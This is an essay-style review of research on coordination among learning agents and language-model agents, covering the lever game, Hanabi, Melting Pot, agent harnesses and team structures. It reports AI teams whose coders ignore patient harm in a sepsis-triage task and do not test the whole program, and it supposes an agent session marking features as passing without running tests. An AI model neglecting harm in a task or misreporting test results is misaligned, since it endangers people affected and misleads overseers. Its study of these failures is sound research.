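*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game for two strangers to illustrate the problem. Each player picks one of ten levers without knowing the other's choice, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The levers have no names or positions that both players could use to single one out, so the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable.

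In a game with ten levers, two agents score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine every time, and earns 1 point with its training partner. An agent from another run probably learns to pull a different one. Across such pairings, the agents match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points. Two agents that have never trained together earn 0.9 if both pull the tenth lever.

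A slight preference for the odd lever doesn't help. If each stranger pulls it with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, their average reward is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Suppose two strangers each choose the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise choose at random among the other nine. Their expected score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is 0.11 when p is 0 and 0.9 when p is 1. As p rises from 0, the score first falls, and it doesn't get back to 0.11 until p reaches about 0.22. Strangers therefore do best by always choosing the tenth lever. Self-play doesn't teach agents to do this, because an agent and its training partner can learn to match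 on a lever that scores 1.

Other-Play, a training method from Hu and colleagues, leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever. In every practice game, the program randomly relabels one partner's levers, swapping only levers that the rules treat alike. Partners who settle on one of the other nine levers then match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so its label never changes.

Other-Play agents still need something in common with their partners. An Other-Play agent paired with a self-play agent earns nothing, because the self-play agent never pulls the odd lever. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe zero-shot coordination as a setting where the designers agree beforehand only on a training algorithm. Designers who agree to use Other-Play therefore don't need to agree on which lever to pull.

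### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players try to play cards in numerical order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points, and they can use hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Playing three wrong cards ends the game. Since hints are scarce, good partners agree on extra meanings for them.

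Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. They trained twelve agents with each of four versions of SAD, varying the network design and the random starting point. Some versions added Other-Play, which shuffled the card colours, and some also trained agents to predict whether each card in their hand was playable or safe to discard.

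| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform almost equally well in self-play, but in cross-play they range from near failure to near mastery. Much of the difference comes from the agents' signals. One SAD agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

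Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that card prediction encourages agents to act on what they can be confident about. The facts about the cards are the same for every agent, but the meaning of a private signal varies between training runs.

Twenty members of a board-game club also played one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, the number that sets a run's chance events. Its score with these similar agents was therefore a poor predictor of its score with people.

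### Codes that never form

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that a standard learning algorithm did not need the special machinery. Learning algorithms commonly include a small reward for keeping choices random, so that an agent keeps exploring. Forkel and colleagues raised this reward from 0.01 to 0.05 in two-player Hanabi, and after training they made each agent always take its most likely action. The self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48, while the cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

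They explain the effect with a game about pets. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, pay 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob wins 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, or he can end the game for 1 point. Under one code, "on" means cat, and under another it means dog. A pair that shares a code earns 10 points, but if Alice uses one code and Bob the other, they lose 10 every time. Strangers average 0 if each code is equally common. Showing the animal earns 10 − 3 = 7 with any sensible partner.

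If the reward for randomness is high enough, the agents learn neither code, because an agent gains little from a signal that its partner answers almost at random. Showing the animal is still worthwhile. Forkel and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training, every run above some level of randomness ends in the same policy, wherever it starts. But that policy can be poor. When showing the animal carries an 8-point penalty, the best plan for strangers earns 2 points. Alice instead learns to end the game for 1 point, because she can't rely on a Bob who sometimes guesses at random.

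The light in this game is a representation outside both agents, because Bob relies on it to learn about the pet and it can mislead him. But Alice's rule for setting the light is in her network and Bob's rule for reading it is in his, so replacing either agent can break their shared code even if the light stays the same.

### Zero-shot coordination in 2026

Other researchers have tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by varying their training partners. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to describe many styles of play and turn each into a program, then trained an agent with these programs as partners. In one test, two agents had to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. An agent trained with partners from separate self-play runs scored 0 with its worst unfamiliar partner, while the POPGEN agent averaged 1.41. In Overcooked, a game in which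 two cooks share a kitchen, the worst-case scores were 0 and 31.2, though POPGEN's result varied greatly across five runs.

An agent trained with many partners may settle for one style that suits all of them moderately well. To avoid this, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) trained several specialists and a program that infers a new partner's intentions and chooses a specialist to match, in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The advantage over a single generalist grew with the number of training partners. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to direct their attention to the same conspicuous objects in their surroundings, which unfamiliar partners can do without a private code.

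The strongest results now come from general-purpose language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a model receives the rules of a game and has up to two hours to write and test a program that plays it. The model can test the program only by having it play with itself, and the finished program plays without consulting the model. On one layout of Overcooked V2, where partners must establish a convention during play, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with strangers. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218, respectively. Programs by different companies' models also worked well together.

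Hanabi is a harder case because human players have their own conventions. Chirra and colleagues paired agents with bots trained on records of human games, and with a bot that follows H-group, a published set of conventions. They gave some of the coding agents a written description of the H-group conventions.

| Agent | With agents from separate runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
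|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm with high randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions not supplied | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained to imitate Fable's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

In Off-Belief Learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play had trouble with three-player Hanabi, where its agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. The network in the last row of the table learned mainly by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that Fable wrote after receiving the conventions.

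The algorithm that almost solved cross-play in Hanabi did worst with the H-group bot. Its agents understand one another because they share a training method, but their hints mean something different from those of human players. Giving Fable the H-group conventions raised its score with the H-group bot by more than 5 points but lowered its score with the bots trained on human games by about 1 point, perhaps because the people in those games followed other conventions.

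The coding agents' success with strangers could come from skill or from a shared background. Six runs of Fable use the same weights, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such shared knowledge may help. When they checked whether the models remembered the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, although its programs beat every earlier method on them. The models also did well on two new layouts. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models may still share habits, such as which side of a kitchen to start from. Such habits would make the coding agents less independent, but their coordination would still be real, since people who have never met also rely on shared habits.

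Most of these studies use separate runs of one program as a stand-in for agents by different designers. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut by building 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game about hidden cards. They discarded the 11 that played badly even with their own partners. Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 with one another, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The shortcut therefore seems sound when agents differ only in programming details, at least for this game and method. The H-group bot shows that it is a poor guide to play with partners who learned in a different way.

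### Melting Pot

Hanabi partners always share a goal, but Melting Pot, a set of tests by DeepMind, also covers groups whose members have conflicting interests. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) build each test from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is a physical setting, made up of a map, its objects and the rules for how things move. The background population is a group of ready-made agents that live there. Researchers can train their own agents in the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but never with the background population. In the test, their agents fill some of the places and background agents fill the rest, and the score is the average reward of the researchers' agents.

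When agents are tested in a group with strangers, the result depends on which side is larger. If the tested agents are in the majority, the test shows whether their way of living together survives a few strangers. If they are in the minority, it often shows whether they can pick up local customs. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting where 16 players grow berries, which ripen faster when most of the field is one colour. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. In one test, four newcomers who prefer red join twelve residents who plant green. Planting red would slow everyone's harvest, so the newcomers do best to follow the residents' choice of green. That custom exists only in the residents' behaviour, so the newcomers have to discover it by watching them.

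Leibo and colleagues found that many agents scored well in training but poorly with unfamiliar partners. In two coordination games, for example, agents that shared their rewards during training did as well with each other as selfish agents did, but scored close to random play with unfamiliar partners. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had no defence against partners that exploited them.

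Agapiou and colleagues had the same problem with a cooking game. In one test, an agent that acted at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent. In a game about keeping two cycles of chemical reactions going, one kind of agent did well with its training group and with strangers, but badly with copies of itself. Leibo and colleagues infer that some members of the training group had become specialists who depended on others. They treat this as a weakness, and Melting Pot deliberately penalises it by drawing the tested agents independently of one another. But the specialists' group did perform the task, using abilities spread over its members. Ten copies of a navy bearing taker could not fix a ship's position either, but that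 would not show that the navigation team was incompetent. Melting Pot measures what each agent can bring to a new group, so a low score can mean that the agents have learned little or that they have divided up what they know.

An agent can score well among strangers because it adapts to them or because it hardly needs them. Twenty-three teams entered a Melting Pot contest that tested their agents in 51 unseen scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the best entries were especially likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation. The winner reportedly used rules written by hand for particular settings.

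### Conventions among language models

Newcomers in Melting Pot meet a custom that already exists, whereas Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a custom forms. They took groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired members at random. Both members of a pair chose a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy saw only a short record of its own recent encounters and did not know it belonged to a group, yet each group settled on a single name. This is the lever game played repeatedly, so the players can find a match by trial and error.

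Some groups preferred certain names even though the individual models did not. A model with no past encounters chose between two names about equally often, yet group after group settled on the same one. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. They also found that a small minority of members who always used a different name could convert everyone else once there were enough of them.

The group's bias may come from how its members respond to past encounters, which the individual test misses because it uses a model with an empty record. Suppose a model at first chooses between the names X and Y with equal probability. After a mismatch, it repeats X 80 per cent of the time but Y only 70 per cent of the time. Half of the first encounters are mismatches, and the members of those pairs choose X next time with an average probability of (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. If matched pairs keep their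 names, X's share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent after one round. Later encounters will tend to enlarge the lead, because the more common name is more likely to produce a match.

In this example, each model has the bias from the start but shows it only when it has something to react to. Testing single models with invented histories could reveal the bias, but researchers would still need to study or simulate the group to find out that such a small difference settles the outcome. The finding is good evidence that tests of isolated models can miss how a population of them will behave. It is weaker evidence for a representation that no individual has, because each copy has its own record of what its partners chose. That record can mislead the copy, for example when the committed minority starts to win and the old name stops working.

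### Interaction that ends inside the agent

Learning in a group can also put information into individuals. In the 2018 preprint *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and each player sees only its own view of the map. The agents played with and against changing members of the population, on maps that changed from game to game, and nobody told them what to pay attention to.

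The researchers then looked for facts about the game in the agents' networks. They could decode many of these facts from the pattern of activity, and some single neurons tracked important ones. One neuron became active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. The agent learned to track this fact about another player because it had teammates, but the neuron that represents it is in the agent's own network.

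A neuron can track a fact without affecting what the agent does. To test whether the agent uses the neuron, an experimenter would have to activate it while the teammate was not carrying the flag, and see whether the agent began to act as if it had a flag carrier to protect. Even so, the case fits the single-agent paradigm well. After training, these agents could join teams with people they had never met, so what they had learned about teammates did not depend on their old partners.

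Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, came closer to a substitution test. Their agents moved through a simulated landscape and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in an order they could not know in advance. An expert, either a program or a person, showed an agent the route, and the agent kept reproducing it after the expert left. It did this without further changes to its weights, so its recurrent memory must have stored the route, at least in outline.

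At first, the expert has the information about the route. The agent can rely on the expert's position alone, and would probably fail if the expert were removed at that point. Later, removing the expert has little effect, so where the information lies depends on when one tests. The agent needed to remember the route because the researchers made the expert disappear partway through many practice sessions.

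### Whether training is a place for representations

The training protocol affects where information ends up and which partners can use it. Chirra and colleagues gave the same models the same tools and time, and varied only the goal. When the goal was the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but lost more with unfamiliar partners. When the goal was to work with unfamiliar partners, the more capable models wrote programs that coordinated better across runs.

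An obvious objection is that training is over by the time the agent acts. If someone copied Alice's finished network to another machine, without any record of how she learned, the copy would work the light exactly as she does. Everything that training contributed now acts through the weights, so the protocol looks like a cause of Alice's inner states and not a place where anything is represented.

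A defender of the wider view can reply that the protocol fixes what a signal means, much as use fixes the meaning of a word. The light in the pet game is physically the same for every pair, so nobody could tell by inspecting the bulb whether "on" means cat or dog. Ni and colleagues describe a game with more possible codes, in which Alice sees one of four numbers and tells Bob which by choosing one of four letters. There are 24 ways to match the numbers to the letters, and each pair that trains together adopts its own. A stranger who decoded Alice's letters with a randomly chosen code would be right a quarter of the time. This reply resembles content externalism, except that meaning depends on the agent's training instead of its surroundings.

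In these games, however, the protocol usually doesn't fix what a signal means if "protocol" refers only to the training recipe. Two self-play runs with the same algorithm, game and rewards can end in opposite codes because of chance events early in training and the way the two partners then adapted to each other. If the protocol includes that whole history, it does determine the code, but a designer could no longer write it down and hand it to someone else. High-randomness training in Hanabi supports the reply better. Agents from separate runs still understand one another's hints, so the recipe nearly determines what a hint means.

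The reply also helps to explain error. Suppose an Alice who learned that "on" means cat is paired with a Bob who learned that it means dog. She sees a cat and switches the light on, and he guesses dog. He has misread the signal if we go by her training, and she has sent the wrong one if we go by his. We need some such standard to say that either of them made a mistake, and on Millikan and Dretske's account it comes from the agent's history.

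But a standard of correctness is not a vehicle. Present use could supply the standard just as well, since Alice's usual partner now reads "on" as cat, whatever happened in training. Suppose two networks got the same weights as a trained pair by accident. Their signals would mean nothing on the historical account, but "on" would mean cat on the present-use account. Either way, they would earn 10 points a game and match the trained pair's cross-play scores with every other agent, so no experiment of this kind can decide between the accounts.

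The experiments therefore support the version in which training is a cause. Training explains why an agent has its inner states and often predicts which other agents will understand it, but the states that guide behaviour during a game are in the agents, in their partners and in signals such as the light. The distinction between training and the states that guide behaviour is less sharp for agents that continue to learn while they act. In Ni and colleagues' game, Bob sees the true number after every round and can work out an unfamiliar Alice's code as they play. Alice is then still shaping him, and her code gradually enters his memory.

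## Language-model agents with files, tools and teammates

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, so an agent built on one has to keep what it learns as text. Much of that text is outside the model, in files, logs and messages from other agents, where researchers can read and change it.

### The parts of a working agent

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent of this kind as a language model and a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop. On each pass it builds a prompt, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply includes a call to a tool, such as a web search or a command that edits a file, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt.

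The model itself stores nothing between calls, so a fact that arises during the task can affect its reply only if the fact is in the context window. Many agents therefore keep memory files, which the model writes with one tool call and reads back with a later one.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from moving work out of the model. Memory stores hold the state of a task, written "skills" hold procedures, and protocols hold the rules for dealing with tools and other agents. Like Norman, they think that an outside aid helps by changing the task. For example, an agent with a file of a project's naming rules only has to find the relevant rule instead of guessing it. Zhou and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers, but only for the practical lesson that the boundary between agent and environment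 is a design choice that affects performance, without committing themselves to the claim that the files are part of a mind.

### One task through a restart

Building a copy of Slack, a workplace chat application, would take an agent far more text than its context window holds, and models tend to lose coherence as the window fills, according to Anthropic. In one of Anthropic's methods, an agent first turns the request into a task list. A coding agent then builds the features one at a time and leaves files for the next session. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, lists the files: a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository (a store of the code and its earlier versions), a start-up script, and flags that record whether each feature passes its tests.

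Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for long tasks that has three separate parts: a sandbox, a harness and a session log. The agent runs code and edits files in the sandbox, an isolated environment, while the harness runs outside it. The session log is outside both and records everything that happens. The harness can add to the log but not rewrite it.

If the harness crashes halfway through the twelfth feature, the service starts a new harness, which fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error. The model can then request a new sandbox, which the service sets up from a standard recipe. The model can also lose information when the context window fills and the harness cuts old messages or replaces them with a summary. It is hard to predict which details later steps will need, but the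 original messages remain in the log, and the agent can fetch any stretch of them.

| Information | Where it is | If the harness crashes | If the sandbox fails | If the context window fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and skills | Model's weights | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Recent messages and tool results | Context window | Harness rebuilds it from the log | Survives | Harness cuts or summarises older parts |
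| Full history of the task | Session log | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Code the agent has sent to the repository | Repository outside the sandbox | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Edits the agent has saved nowhere else | Sandbox | Survives | Lost | Survives |

The first version of the service kept all three parts in one container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. Whether an agent can resume its task therefore depends on where the log is stored, because the model's weights contain nothing about the task.

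The test flags are representations in the full sense. If one session marks a feature as passing without running the tests, the next session will probably leave any bug in it unfixed, because it uses the flags to choose its work. The agent also writes the flags itself and reads them when it needs them, which makes it more like Otto than Digital Andy was. It finds events in the log by position, so it has to know roughly where to look or else do the long unindexed search that the Library Theorem describes.

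These agents are unusually easy to study. Hutchins had to record crews at work and reconstruct how information moved between them, but a researcher can reconstruct an agent's whole run from its session log, which includes every model call, tool call and result, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Researchers can also run substitution tests on an agent's parts.

### Changing the program and keeping the model

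Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran a comparison of this kind with agents acting as personal assistants. Between 4 and 16 people each had an agent, and the agents together arranged a shared food order or a booking. One person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the researchers checked whether the final order honoured it.

The agents sent one another direct messages, but an agent could place the order before a message had entered its context. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, but had it in context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. The order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the request was in context, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it was not.

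The researchers then reran failed attempts with the same models, changing only the program around them. The table shows the share of reruns that followed the request.

| Change to the program | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| An agent can't place the order until it has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
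| The same rule, with notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failures disappeared on a plain rerun, so the improvements would look much larger without the first row. The rule about reading messages still added 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. The model was the same and another agent already knew about the request, so the gain came from putting that information in the context of the agent that needed it before that agent acted. More than a quarter of the reruns failed even with the rule, so reading a message does not guarantee that an agent will act on it.

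*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment whose two conditions differed only in which agents worked together. Groups of nine agents, all copies of the same model, saw the same record of past results, and each agent decided where to send a request. A group could complete at most eight jobs. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers nine times each, and therefore the same 216 prompts.

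Groups that ran on OpenAI's Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when their members had the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. For Google's Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it was given, so different numbers couldn't improve its results.

The Sol agents sent almost the same number of requests to destination A in both conditions (160 and 158 of 216), so the difference must come from how those requests were spread across the groups. Identical agents that read the same number probably tend to make the same choice, so some groups crowd one destination while others neglect it. Unlike in the lever game, the copies do better here when they choose differently. An experimenter who tested each agent alone would have seen the same behaviour in both conditions and missed the effect.

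### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their answers together.
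- In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent hands out the work and checks it.
- In a decentralized team, every agent can discuss the task with every other.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion.

Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The table shows the percentage by which the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team differed from the single agent's score.

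| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 0.629 | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
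| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3 per cent, so whether to add agents depends almost entirely on the task. A financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations, while the orchestrator combines what they find.

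The planning tasks come from the video game Minecraft, in which a player combines materials to make objects. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did necessary work. Because total computation was fixed, the team's messages used up computation that a single agent would have used on the task.

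Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Office tasks are a mild exception, since decentralized teams did better there even though single agents scored 0.629. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts performance from the model's ability, the task and measures of how the agents coordinate. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation in combinations not used to fit it, and correctly predicted the best structure for 87 per cent of them. But a simpler formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so the coordination measures added very little. The combinations used for testing also came from the same six sets of tasks as those used for fitting, so the 87 per cent is a poor guide to new kinds of work.

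A fixed budget allows a fair comparison of structures, but people often add agents to apply more computation to a problem at once. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports, however, that when agents built web applications, the text each one processed fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again because of coordination.

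Teams can also fail to use what their members know. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that self-organising teams of agents tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, and that larger teams did this more. They had more trouble using the expert's knowledge than identifying the expert. In Wegner's terms, they had a good directory of who knew what but didn't act on it. Averaging also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead them.

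### Diffusion of responsibility

Researchers at Anthropic had found that teams of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

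No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient, while an average of $1,000 pays for treating only 14. The share of cases a program catches therefore shows which goal its builders favoured.

Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that couldn't message one another. Every agent in a team ran the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other Claude models.

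Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from research showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. They had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. The coders kept to their own modules, as the manager had told them to, and sometimes ignored harm that they would have dealt with if working alone.

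The researchers then changed the team. The table gives the average gain in the share of cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the original team. The last column gives the gain that remains after adjusting statistically for whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
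| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document from the manager to all coders | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety document and responsible coder | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Only the combination of a safety document and a responsible coder reliably matched the single agent across models. Having agents review one another's work did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program did not either, as one would expect if responsibility fades when many agents share it.

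Giving every coder the safety document, which stated the safety goal, didn't make teams test their programs or notice problems more often. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own module. Making one coder responsible did restore testing. So the teams seem to have failed mainly because no agent had the job of checking the whole program against the goal, and less because the agents didn't know the goal. The navy's plotter has such a job, since every bearing has to fit with the others on the chart.

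The effect of the responsible coder is well supported because the researchers chose which teams had one. It is less certain that testing, noticing and fixing explain the effect, because teams that tested their programs may have differed in other ways too. The model that marked the transcripts was also given the number of patients each program had missed. It had to quote evidence for every mark, but this information could still have made it more likely to mark neglect in the worst runs. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

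### One agent each or one for everybody

The agents in those teams worked for the same employer. Paliskara and colleagues also studied agents that served different people who shared a limited resource, and compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent that submitted jobs against a shared computing budget too small for all of them. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they couldn't.

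Larger groups did worse, partly because a smaller share of their agents ever acted. As groups grew from 4 agents to 16, that share fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every size. For 4 and 8 users, a lead told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator. This fits the finding about the responsible coder, since in both cases somebody was responsible for the work as a whole.

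Another setting shows whether agents fail because they lack the facts or because they don't act on them. Urgent patients called a clinic with a full calendar, and each had an agent that could move a routine appointment to make room. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. Teams of Opus 5 agents got 70 per cent of these patients seen in time and rebooked the patients they displaced, while the coordinator managed 85 per cent. In 80 per cent of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57 per cent, the agent handling the case had them when it last acted. Sonnet 5 teams more often failed because no single agent ever had all the facts.

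Three instructions to the agents raised Opus 5's success across all the scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent: not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. This can't be fairly compared with the coordinator's 84.3 per cent, because the researchers reported results with these instructions only for the team. But the instructions gave the agents no new facts about any patient, so a large part of the original shortfall came from how they used the facts they had.

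The clinic's agents also shared patient notes and a calendar. Opus 5 agents did better when they could use only these (81.0 per cent) than when they could also send messages (69.5 per cent on the same episodes). The notes and calendar were enough to coordinate them, as in stigmergy, where agents coordinate through marks left in a shared environment. The messages seem to have made performance worse. In the computing-budget setting, which had no such notes, agents did far worse without messages.

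### Two million agents on MoltBook

In all these experiments, the designers gave the agents a task and decided who could communicate with whom. MoltBook is a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment without having to read or answer one another. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether collective intelligence appears without such a design. Here collective intelligence means that a group outperforms its members, not that it has Woolley and colleagues' general factor.

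Their condition is that

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is what agent i achieves alone on problem x, and g is what the group achieves when its members interact in the way I describes. The group has to beat its best member, which is a stricter test than beating the average. The pattern of interaction matters because agents that never read one another's posts are just n separate agents, however capable they are.

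Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, through accounts that looked like ordinary MoltBook agents. 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comments, and the threads as a whole reached the right answer to 0.14 per cent. The two models that agents on the platform used most often, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly on their own.

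Only 35 questions drew comments. Of these, the threads solved three, GPT-5.2 alone solved five and Sonnet 4.6 solved seven. These differences are too small to show that discussion made the answers worse, and in a later run on the same questions GPT-5.2 alone solved only three, the same as the threads. But there is also no sign that the group beat its best member. For four questions, at least one comment contained the right answer, so the threads as a whole did slightly worse than their best individual comments. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

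To check whether the agents could combine information at all, Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, the problem might be to find a basketball player's total score over four years, with the number of games per year in one comment and the points per game in another. The agents did not reply to 93 of the posts. They left 17 comments on the other ten, of which 12 were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 of those were correct.

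An agent could get the right answer only by combining several comments, so the agents that replied were able to do this. If agents generally couldn't combine information, most of these attempts would have been wrong. MoltBook lacked replies. The evidence is 12 attempts at easy problems by agents that chose to answer, so it doesn't show how well the average agent on the platform would do, or whether a thread could solve a harder problem this way.

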